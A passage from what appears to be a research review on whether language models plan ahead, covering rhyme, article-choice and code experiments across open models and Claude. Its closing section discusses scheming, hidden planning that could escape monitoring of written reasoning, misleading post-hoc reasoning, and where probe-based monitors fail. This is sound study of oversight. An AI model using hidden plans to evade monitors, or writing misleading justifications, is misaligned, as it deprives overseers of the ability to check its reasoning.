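They put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and had the model translate it into English. As $\alpha$ moved from the typical value for consonants to that for vowels, all three models switched from mostly choosing "a" to mostly choosing "an". The models can't have stored "an" and the artificial word as a unit, because the word did not exist during training. However, the model only had to look up the word in the Chinese sentence, whereas in the "accountant" prompt it has to come up with the noun itself.

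Kim and Lee studied that harder case with passages from Wikipedia. They trained a linear map to predict the model's final activity at an article from its activity just before the article. The word after the article was among the top five predictions up to about 90% of the time, much more often than words after randomly chosen tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 82% after articles and 45% after random tokens. They then used the map in reverse to find the direction in the earlier activity that corresponds to a vowel sound. Changing the activity along this direction flipped the article in 84% to 90% of cases in the smaller models and 86% in the 70B model.

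The flips are less informative than these percentages suggest. In the training passages, a vowel sound always follows "an", so the map could have learned to predict the vowel from the model's choice of "an". The reversed direction might then represent that choice rather than a forecast of the noun. The effect also appears only in late layers, where the model may already have chosen the article. The experiment with artificial tokens does not have this problem, so it answers the objection better.

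Kim and Lee found similar results for Italian and French, where some articles also depend on the sound of the next word. They used models trained for those languages, so their results lend some support to the idea that Qwen3 did poorly with "el" and "la" because its Spanish is poor. The support is limited, though, because their tests involved predicting a noun's sound rather than its gender.

### Planned tokens in Python code

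The article experiments test planning only one token ahead. Nainani and colleagues looked for longer plans in Python code written by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They used MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises with automatic tests, and selected 60 problems that the model could solve. Their feature search, which found no planned rhyme in the carrot couplet, labelled 13 of the problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave no clear label to the other 36.

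In one problem, the model has to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the mark, the second element of each entry. Python counts from zero, so this element has index 1, and the model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma, but a feature that promotes it is already active at the word "sorted" when the model is about to write the comma. Suppressing this feature makes the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma, so the program sorts by the wrong element and fails its test.

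Eight tokens is about the distance between the line break and the rhyme in a couplet. But the feature is in the model's first layer, and `key=lambda x: x[1]` is a stock phrase in Python. The feature may promote the whole phrase after "sorted", similar to how the "say night" features in Qwen3 seem to promote "in the night".

In another problem, the model must write a program that finds the largest number a list of digits can form. The correct program begins with `digits.sort()`. A feature for "sort" is active in layer 17 just before the model writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed it, the model began with `max_num = 0` and wrote a program that finds the largest single digit. This example is more convincing because the model seems to write "digits" in order to sort it, but "sort" comes only a few tokens later.

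A third example shows that the criteria can be met where no plan is possible. The task is "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", and the answer contains the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" in the formula to a feature at the word "find". But activity at "find" can depend only on the words up to that point, and none of them mention tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing the feature changed the program, so the model uses whatever the feature represents, but that cannot be a plan for this formula. If other labels have the same problem, the count of 13 is too high.

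The researchers put other doubtful cases in their "can't say" class. In one, a feature promoted "for", a word that appears later in the program but also in the code already written. In another, suppressing features for a minus sign made the model write rows of quotation marks. Excluding such cases makes sense, but excluding the first kind means the method can't detect a plan to reuse a word from the prompt, and words are often reused in code.

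Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, even within a single program. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it planned and when it improvised.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, but the planning problems may be harder. In the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features for "2" and for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, $1+2(n-1)$. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that already exists in the base model.

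Tuning did not help the Qwen3 models on every task. From 1.7B upwards, the base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an", while only tuned models became reliable at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, because the article prompts resemble ordinary text and arithmetic is a focus of tuning.

### Where looking ahead lowers the loss

A model can leave choosing a rhyme until late because the cue word stays in the text, and Ma and Rui found that most models continue to rely on that word. But a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes a noun such as "accountant", and nothing earlier in the sentence shows whether that noun will begin with a vowel.

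The difference matters in training. About 23% of the nouns in Hanna and Ameisen's dataset take "an". A model that knew only this proportion would have an average loss at the article of

$$-0.77\ln 0.77 - 0.23\ln 0.23 \approx 0.54$$

A model that always identified the noun could bring this close to zero. The "accountant" features help predict the very next token, so they are breadcrumbs in Wu and colleagues' sense. Articles are also among the most common words in English, so training frequently rewards this kind of lookahead.

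Storing a rhyme at the line break brings a smaller and later benefit. It can help the model predict the middle of the line, but only to the extent that the poet chose those words with the ending in mind. It doesn't help with predicting the rhyming word itself if the model can look back at the cue word at that point. Couplets are also rare compared with articles.

Hanna and Ameisen give a similar explanation for their results. They think models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with those where planning reduces the loss most, and that a small model may lack the capacity to learn the rest. This would explain why Qwen3 14B can prepare for "accountant" but does little to prepare for "laid". The mechanisms also differ between tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when a model answers questions.

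The usual training method may further reduce the pressure to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", it still makes its next prediction from the text with "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which models continue from their own output, could create more pressure to plan.

No one has yet tested this explanation by changing how much a model gains from planning a rhyme. Work on other tasks offers indirect support. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that when Llama and Qwen models generated random samples, their activity predicted nearby samples much better than distant ones. *LightMTP* (2026) describes a way of training models to predict several tokens ahead, which made later tokens easier to read with linear probes but next-token prediction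 slightly worse. Two other methods worsened next-token prediction about a hundred times as much for the same gain, so the harm from representing later tokens depends heavily on how the model learns to do it.

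## What the weaker and negative results imply

The studies of open models tested different parts of the Claude 3.5 Haiku result, so simply counting successes and failures would be misleading. The table compares their findings with the four claims about that model.

| Study | Models | Main test | Holds the rhyming word early | Causes the ending | Shapes the middle words | Sits at the newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
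| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering, then refilling the last word | Rhyme sound yes; weak evidence for a specific word | Yes, in all | Yes, in all | Clear only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Probing and patching | Rhyme readable at the newline, mainly in larger models | Yes, from the cue word; weak in the two smallest Qwen3 models | Not tested | Clear only in Gemma 3 27B |
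| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Attribution graphs and feature steering | Mostly a rhyme sound; a specific word in a few 14B couplets | Yes, at 8B and 14B | No strong evidence | Not tested separately |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, tuned | Feature search on one couplet | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Jacopin | Four base models, 0.6B to 2B | Feature injection; patching in Gemma 2 2B | Not found at the newline | Only just before the rhyme | Not tested directly | Not found |

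Gemma 3 27B comes closest to reproducing the whole result. Steering it at the newline changes how the next line ends, and the words in the middle of that line change to fit the new rhyme. But nobody has clearly shown that the model represents a particular word at the newline rather than just a rhyme sound.

The biggest disagreement is about the middle words in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every Qwen3 model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen find hardly any.

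### The disagreement over Qwen3

Both teams changed the rhyme and then asked whether the new middle words suited it, but their tests differ in almost every other respect.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | The average difference between two rhyme families, added in one layer | Features that a rule picked out as rhyme sounds |
| Rhymes | Ten common families | Whatever rhymes came up in couplets on 43 topics |
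| Second lines | 50 random samples for each first line | The most likely line for each first line |
| First line during the test | Deleted | Present |
| Steering during the test | Off | On |
| Success | The right rhyme comes up more often than chance | The new rhyme comes up more often after the new words than after the old ones |

Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. As a result, their steering switched fewer rhymes than that of Maar and colleagues, which left fewer lines in which to look for preparation for the new rhyme.

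The first line matters even more. If it is deleted and the steering is off, the only clue to the rhyme is in the second line, such as "golden" before "light". If the first line is present and the steering is on, the model is already biased toward "-ight" words and could produce one after many other phrases, so "golden" would hardly affect the result.

The two measures of success also measure different things. Maar and colleagues' chance level is a fair baseline because each rhyme family serves as both target and comparison, so an ending that is common in all verse raises both the success rate and the chance level. But lines can beat chance with only a slight tendency to end in the target rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the new words help a model reach a rhyme it is already writing towards, which is harder to show.

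Both results can therefore be right. Most likely, Qwen3 prepares its rhymes weakly and late. The look-back circuit still allows it to adjust a word or two before the rhyme, which may be enough to pass the test with the first line deleted. The teams don't treat their findings as contradictory. Maar and colleagues describe their finding that planning is weaker in smaller models as consistent with the Qwen3 study.

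Such late preparation meets the broader definition of backward planning, but it is much less than writing a whole line so that it can end with "rabbit". Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", which is too strong if they mean the mechanism reported in Claude.

To measure how early the preparation starts, researchers could extend the test by deleting the first line and then removing the last two, three or four words of the second, not just the last one. If Qwen3 prepares only at the end of the line, its success should fall to chance after a cut of two or three words, more quickly than in a model that prepares from the start. Maar and colleagues have published their generated couplets, so the extension would need no new steering.

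### Is the plan somewhere else?

When a study finds no plan, the model may not have one, may store it at a position the study didn't test, or may represent it in a form the method can't detect. Jacopin considers similar explanations for the small models and describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

In the larger Qwen3 and Llama models, the rhyme depends on another position, the cue word, which a model has to read even if it improvises. Late layers at the cue word might also hold a chosen ending, but Ma and Rui's patches can't show this because their paired prompts have different cue words.

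Patching between two first lines that end in the same word would be more informative. Suppose both end in "tight", but one usually leads to "night" and the other to "light". If copying the vector at "tight" from the first prompt into the second changed the second's ending to "night", the vector would have to contain more than the sound of "tight". The additional information might be only the subject of the line, so the experiment would work best with endings that suit similar subjects.

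The same question is open for Claude. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse Claude's activity on the last word of the first line. Claude may therefore use both positions, as Gemma 2 9B does.

### Size, family and training

Model size alone does not explain which models store a rhyme at the newline. Patching the newline changed 2% of rhymes in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% in Gemma 3 27B, which has well under half as many parameters. Gemma 2 9B also has a clear newline effect, while the larger Gemma 3 12B has none. Size could still matter within Gemma 3, where only the largest model shows the effect, but with one model at each size, nobody can separate size from other differences in training.

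Using features to compare models of different sizes has a further problem, because each model needs its own transcoder. Jacopin compared Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B using transcoders of the same type and width. For one rhyme, injection multiplied the target word's probability by 157 in the smaller model and by 16 in the larger one. Neither probability reached five in a million, so this is weak evidence about planning, but it shows that an apparent size trend can run in the wrong direction. Across Jacopin's experiments, the size of the effect depended more on the transcoder than on the model.

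This objection applies less to Hanna and Ameisen's upward trend. Their transcoders have the same number of features per layer at every model size, which should, if anything, favour the smaller models. The larger models also rhymed more often and chose "an" more accurately, and neither measurement uses a transcoder.

Both models with a clear newline effect are Gemma models, but several other Gemma models don't show it. Unlike Llama, Gemma uses sliding-window attention, where some layers can attend only to recent tokens, and this might teach a model to collect information at line breaks. But a couplet is far shorter than the window, and the smaller Gemma 3 models share the design. Ma and Rui leave open which part of the architecture or training accounts for the difference.

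Instruction tuning doesn't explain the difference between these results either. Maar and colleagues found the newline effect in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so tuning did not create it. Tuning also isn't enough on its own, since Hanna and Ameisen found little preparation in tuned Qwen3 models.

Jacopin suggests that the number of layers is the deciding factor, and that a model with up to 16 layers can search for a rhyme but can't keep its choice until the output. This hypothesis comes from comparing Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26. When Jacopin converted each layer's activity into word predictions, rhyming words appeared in Gemma from layer 14 and stayed until the end. In Llama they appeared in layers 11 to 14 and were gone by layer 15.

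Jacopin also skipped groups of layers in Gemma 2 2B while it wrote ten couplets:

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5 to 9 | 7 of 10 |
| 24 and 25 | 8 of 10 |
| 22 to 25 | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows suggest that layers 22 and 23 help with rhyming. But the drop from two couplets to none could easily be due to chance, and removing other layers made the model rhyme much more often, which is hard to explain if the main obstacle is a lack of layers. The 1B Llama model also followed a new cue word in 59% of Ma and Rui's completions, so 16 layers are enough for many rhymes. Depth doesn't explain the newline effect in larger models either. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, Qwen3 32B has 64 and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Jacopin proposes testing the idea on models that differ in depth but have the same training.

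Hanna and Ameisen, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, argue that teacher forcing, the usual training method, may reduce the pressure to plan. This could help explain why planning is weak in general, but not why Gemma 3 27B differs from Llama 3.1 70B, since such models are normally all pretrained this way.

Newline storage may also be rare because models can rhyme well without it. Without it, Llama 3 3B rhymes about as often as Gemma 3 27B. If so, newline storage would be one of several workable ways to rhyme, and which one a model learns could depend on small details of its training.

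### What a transcoder graph can miss

The limits of feature-finding tools can't explain the newline results in Ma and Rui's models or in Gemma 2 2B, because patching moves the whole vector and doesn't depend on learned features. Those limits could explain why no planned-word features were found in Qwen3, and why the feature search failed in the one couplet that Nainani and colleagues examined.

Standard graphs don't show why a head attends where it does, so Hanna and Ameisen had to test the look-back mechanism by intervening. The graphs can also leave out positions that information passes through, because their nodes are mostly features of feed-forward layers and a connection between two nodes can pass through attention heads in several layers. In Gemma 3 27B, heads copy the rhyme to the newline and later heads presumably copy it onwards, while the feed-forward layers at the newline seem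 to play no important part. A graph might therefore connect the cue word directly to the second line and show no important feature at the newline, even though the newline is the site identified by patching.

More generally, a search can find no features for an ability that a model clearly has. Jacopin searched 2.5 million transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B for ones specific to code or cooking and found 1,883 candidates for code and 628 for cooking, all of them false positives. Yet the tuned version of the same model solved all 60 programming problems that Nainani and colleagues selected for their study.

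Hanna and Ameisen faced the same uncertainty when they studied "is" and "are". They often found features for the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but fewer for larger numbers. They could not tell whether the models represent small numbers specially or whether the transcoders had failed to learn features for larger ones.

An important step can also go unlabeled in a graph because it passes through an error node. In the experiment with Chinese measure words, the graphs often had no feature for the specific measure word. Yet about half of the effect disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen held later features fixed, so later feed-forward layers must have contributed something that the graphs did not label. The same comparison on couplets could show whether rhyme features influence the middle words through unlabeled steps.

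A limited search can also miss a plan that the tool could detect. Nainani and colleagues searched only among the features that contributed most to the next token, so they could have missed a plan that mattered only later in the line.

Then there is the number of prompts, since each graph describes only one. If a model plans a fraction $p$ of its rhymes and the tool detects a plan with probability $d$, the chance of finding nothing in $n$ independent poems is

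$$(1-pd)^n$$

If a model plans half of its rhymes, even a perfect tool will find no planning in a single couplet half of the time. If the tool detects nothing in 100 poems, then $pd$, the chance that the model plans a rhyme and the tool detects it, is probably below about 3%. But this doesn't separate $p$ from $d$, so the model might plan often while the tool rarely detects it. The same ambiguity affects the share of poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features.

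### Tools that could settle the open cases

Gemma 3 27B is the best open model for a closer comparison with Claude, and researchers can now trace its features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) evaluates six transcoder sets from the Gemma Scope collection, two each for the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. A graph of the 27B model's features as it writes a couplet could show whether it represents particular candidate words, as Claude does with "rabbit" and "habit", or only a rhyme sound.

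The evaluation also gives a reason for caution about using graphs to predict what an intervention will do. It compares how a feed-forward layer and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. In late layers, the transcoders matched the original layer less well than a sparse selection of its own neurons did, scoring 0.1 to 0.2 lower on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Except in the last few layers, nearly all of the transcoders' accuracy on this measure came from features that closely resemble single neurons.

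Neurons may therefore be a useful alternative to transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen mention 2025 work by Arora and colleagues suggesting that circuit tracing may be possible with neurons alone. Because every model already has neurons, this would make it much easier to compare Gemma, Qwen and Llama, but it would not solve the problem of frozen attention.

To explain why the heads attend where they do, researchers would need the extended graphs that Kamath and colleagues developed, which explain attention patterns in terms of features. In Qwen3, such a graph could show whether the "near end of line" features cause the heads to attend to the cue word. In Gemma 3 27B, it could show why the five heads at the newline attend to the cue word and why later heads attend to the newline.

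Anthropic's method of estimating a direction for each word in the vocabulary could also help, because it requires access to a model's internals but no transcoder. Researchers could check whether the direction for a likely ending stands out at the newline in Gemma 3 27B, then swap it with the direction for another word in the same rhyme family, at that token only. If the ending and the middle words both changed to suit the new word, Gemma would be the first open model shown to meet all four claims.

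### What remains of the Claude result

None of these studies refutes the original finding, because none tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. A negative result in Gemma 2 2B or Qwen3 14B shows that those models may work differently. It would be evidence against the finding about Claude only if all language models had to solve the task in the same way, and the open models already solve it in at least two ways.

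The results from the open models do support a weaker general claim, that activity at the end of the first line determines the rhyme and that the rhyme influences some of the words before it. A model that keeps rereading the cue word would also fit this claim.

The more distinctive parts of the Claude result have less support. Only two open models show clear evidence for the newline site, if base and tuned versions count as one. The evidence that an open model chooses a particular rhyming word early is weaker still. It consists mainly of the partial "night" and "light" steering and the few word features in Qwen3 14B. The newline site may not be common to all Claude models, since replacing the newline vector changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not in Opus 4.6.

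Of these gaps, the one about particular words matters most for deciding whether a model plans. A model that chose "rabbit" early and wrote a line to reach it would be planning even if it stored the word at the comma. Storing only a rhyme sound at the newline shows less planning, however unusual the location.

### Two readings for circuit tracing

This work can be read as showing that circuit tracing used a lot of compute and storage to find something that simpler methods can locate. Maar and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder for even one modest-sized model takes days on a powerful GPU. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that, once the transcoders are trained, their experiments take about one day on a single high-end GPU and need around 3 terabytes of storage.

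Patching needs none of this. Ma and Rui estimate that even steering with average differences needs 10 to 100 times as much data as patching, though the two methods identified the same location. Researchers were able to use these methods to test the newline in models from three families, including one with 70 billion parameters.

The other reading is that patching and steering took little effort because circuit tracing had already suggested what to test. The graphs of Claude gave later researchers a specific position to patch and the idea that the rhyme might shape the middle of the line. Patching can show that Qwen3 depends on the cue word, but it would not have suggested the explanation that came from the graphs, that the model detects when a line is nearly over and then attends to earlier text.

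The first reading is right about how to check whether a mechanism is general, since patching is usually the better way to test a position and an effect across many models once a graph has suggested them. The second is right about discovery, especially when researchers don't know what information to look for. A graph of one model should therefore be treated as a source of hypotheses about other models, not as evidence that they share its mechanism. Interventions that use features also need controls, as Jacopin's corrected replication claim shows.

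### Hidden planning as a safety concern

Hanna and Ameisen connect this research to scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal. In earlier experiments, researchers induced scheming and caught it by reading the models' written reasoning. A model that could plan without writing anything down might escape this monitoring. Nainani and colleagues also warn that hidden planning could help a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning.

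Choosing a rhyme is very different from scheming. When a model completes a couplet, the goal is obvious, the task takes a few words, and the cue word is visible in the text. A secret goal might affect many decisions over a long task without any single word revealing it. Rhyme experiments can show whether a model is able to use an internal representation to prepare later text, but not whether it has a secret goal.

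The negative results are also weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, because the internals of a model that can't do a task reveal little about how a more capable model does it. The tested models struggle with more complex planning tasks, so Hanna and Ameisen kept to simple ones. They could not, for example, study cases where Claude works backwards from an answer and writes misleading reasoning to justify it.

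Even simple planning can appear with a modest increase in model size, as it did in Qwen3 for the choice between "a" and "an". A study of only the smallest models would have missed it. Frontier models also receive much more training on their own output, which Hanna and Ameisen expect to increase the pressure to plan. But a model that can reason at length in writing may have less need for hidden plans, and small models can't show which effect is stronger.

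A probe can detect a future word that the model doesn't use, as happened with the rhyme at the newline in Gemma 3 12B. A monitor that treated every readable future word as a hidden plan would therefore raise false alarms on ordinary text. Probes could still help researchers decide where to look, provided the researchers then test whether the information affects what the model does. A failed probe doesn't rule out a hidden plan, since researchers may have probed the wrong token or looked for the wrong concept.

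Testing for an effect is harder when the goal is unknown, because researchers have no obvious second prompt to patch from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing backwards from a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first find a direction in the model's activity that causes the action, then build a graph of what contributed to it. Few researchers have tried this, and the graphs would miss the same things as the graphs for couplets.

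The look-back mechanism also suggests a way to examine misleading reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a prompt biases a model towards a wrong answer and the model then writes an argument for it. They argue that this is hidden planning, because the model must already represent the answer when it writes the argument. But the bias stays in the prompt, just as the cue word stays in a couplet, so the model could keep looking back at it without storing a plan. Patching the biasing part of the prompt separately from later tokens, as Ma and Rui did with the cue word and the newline, could show whether the model looks back or stores a plan. The difference matters for monitoring because a person can find a biasing hint by reading the prompt, whereas a goal that the model formed itself may not appear in the text.
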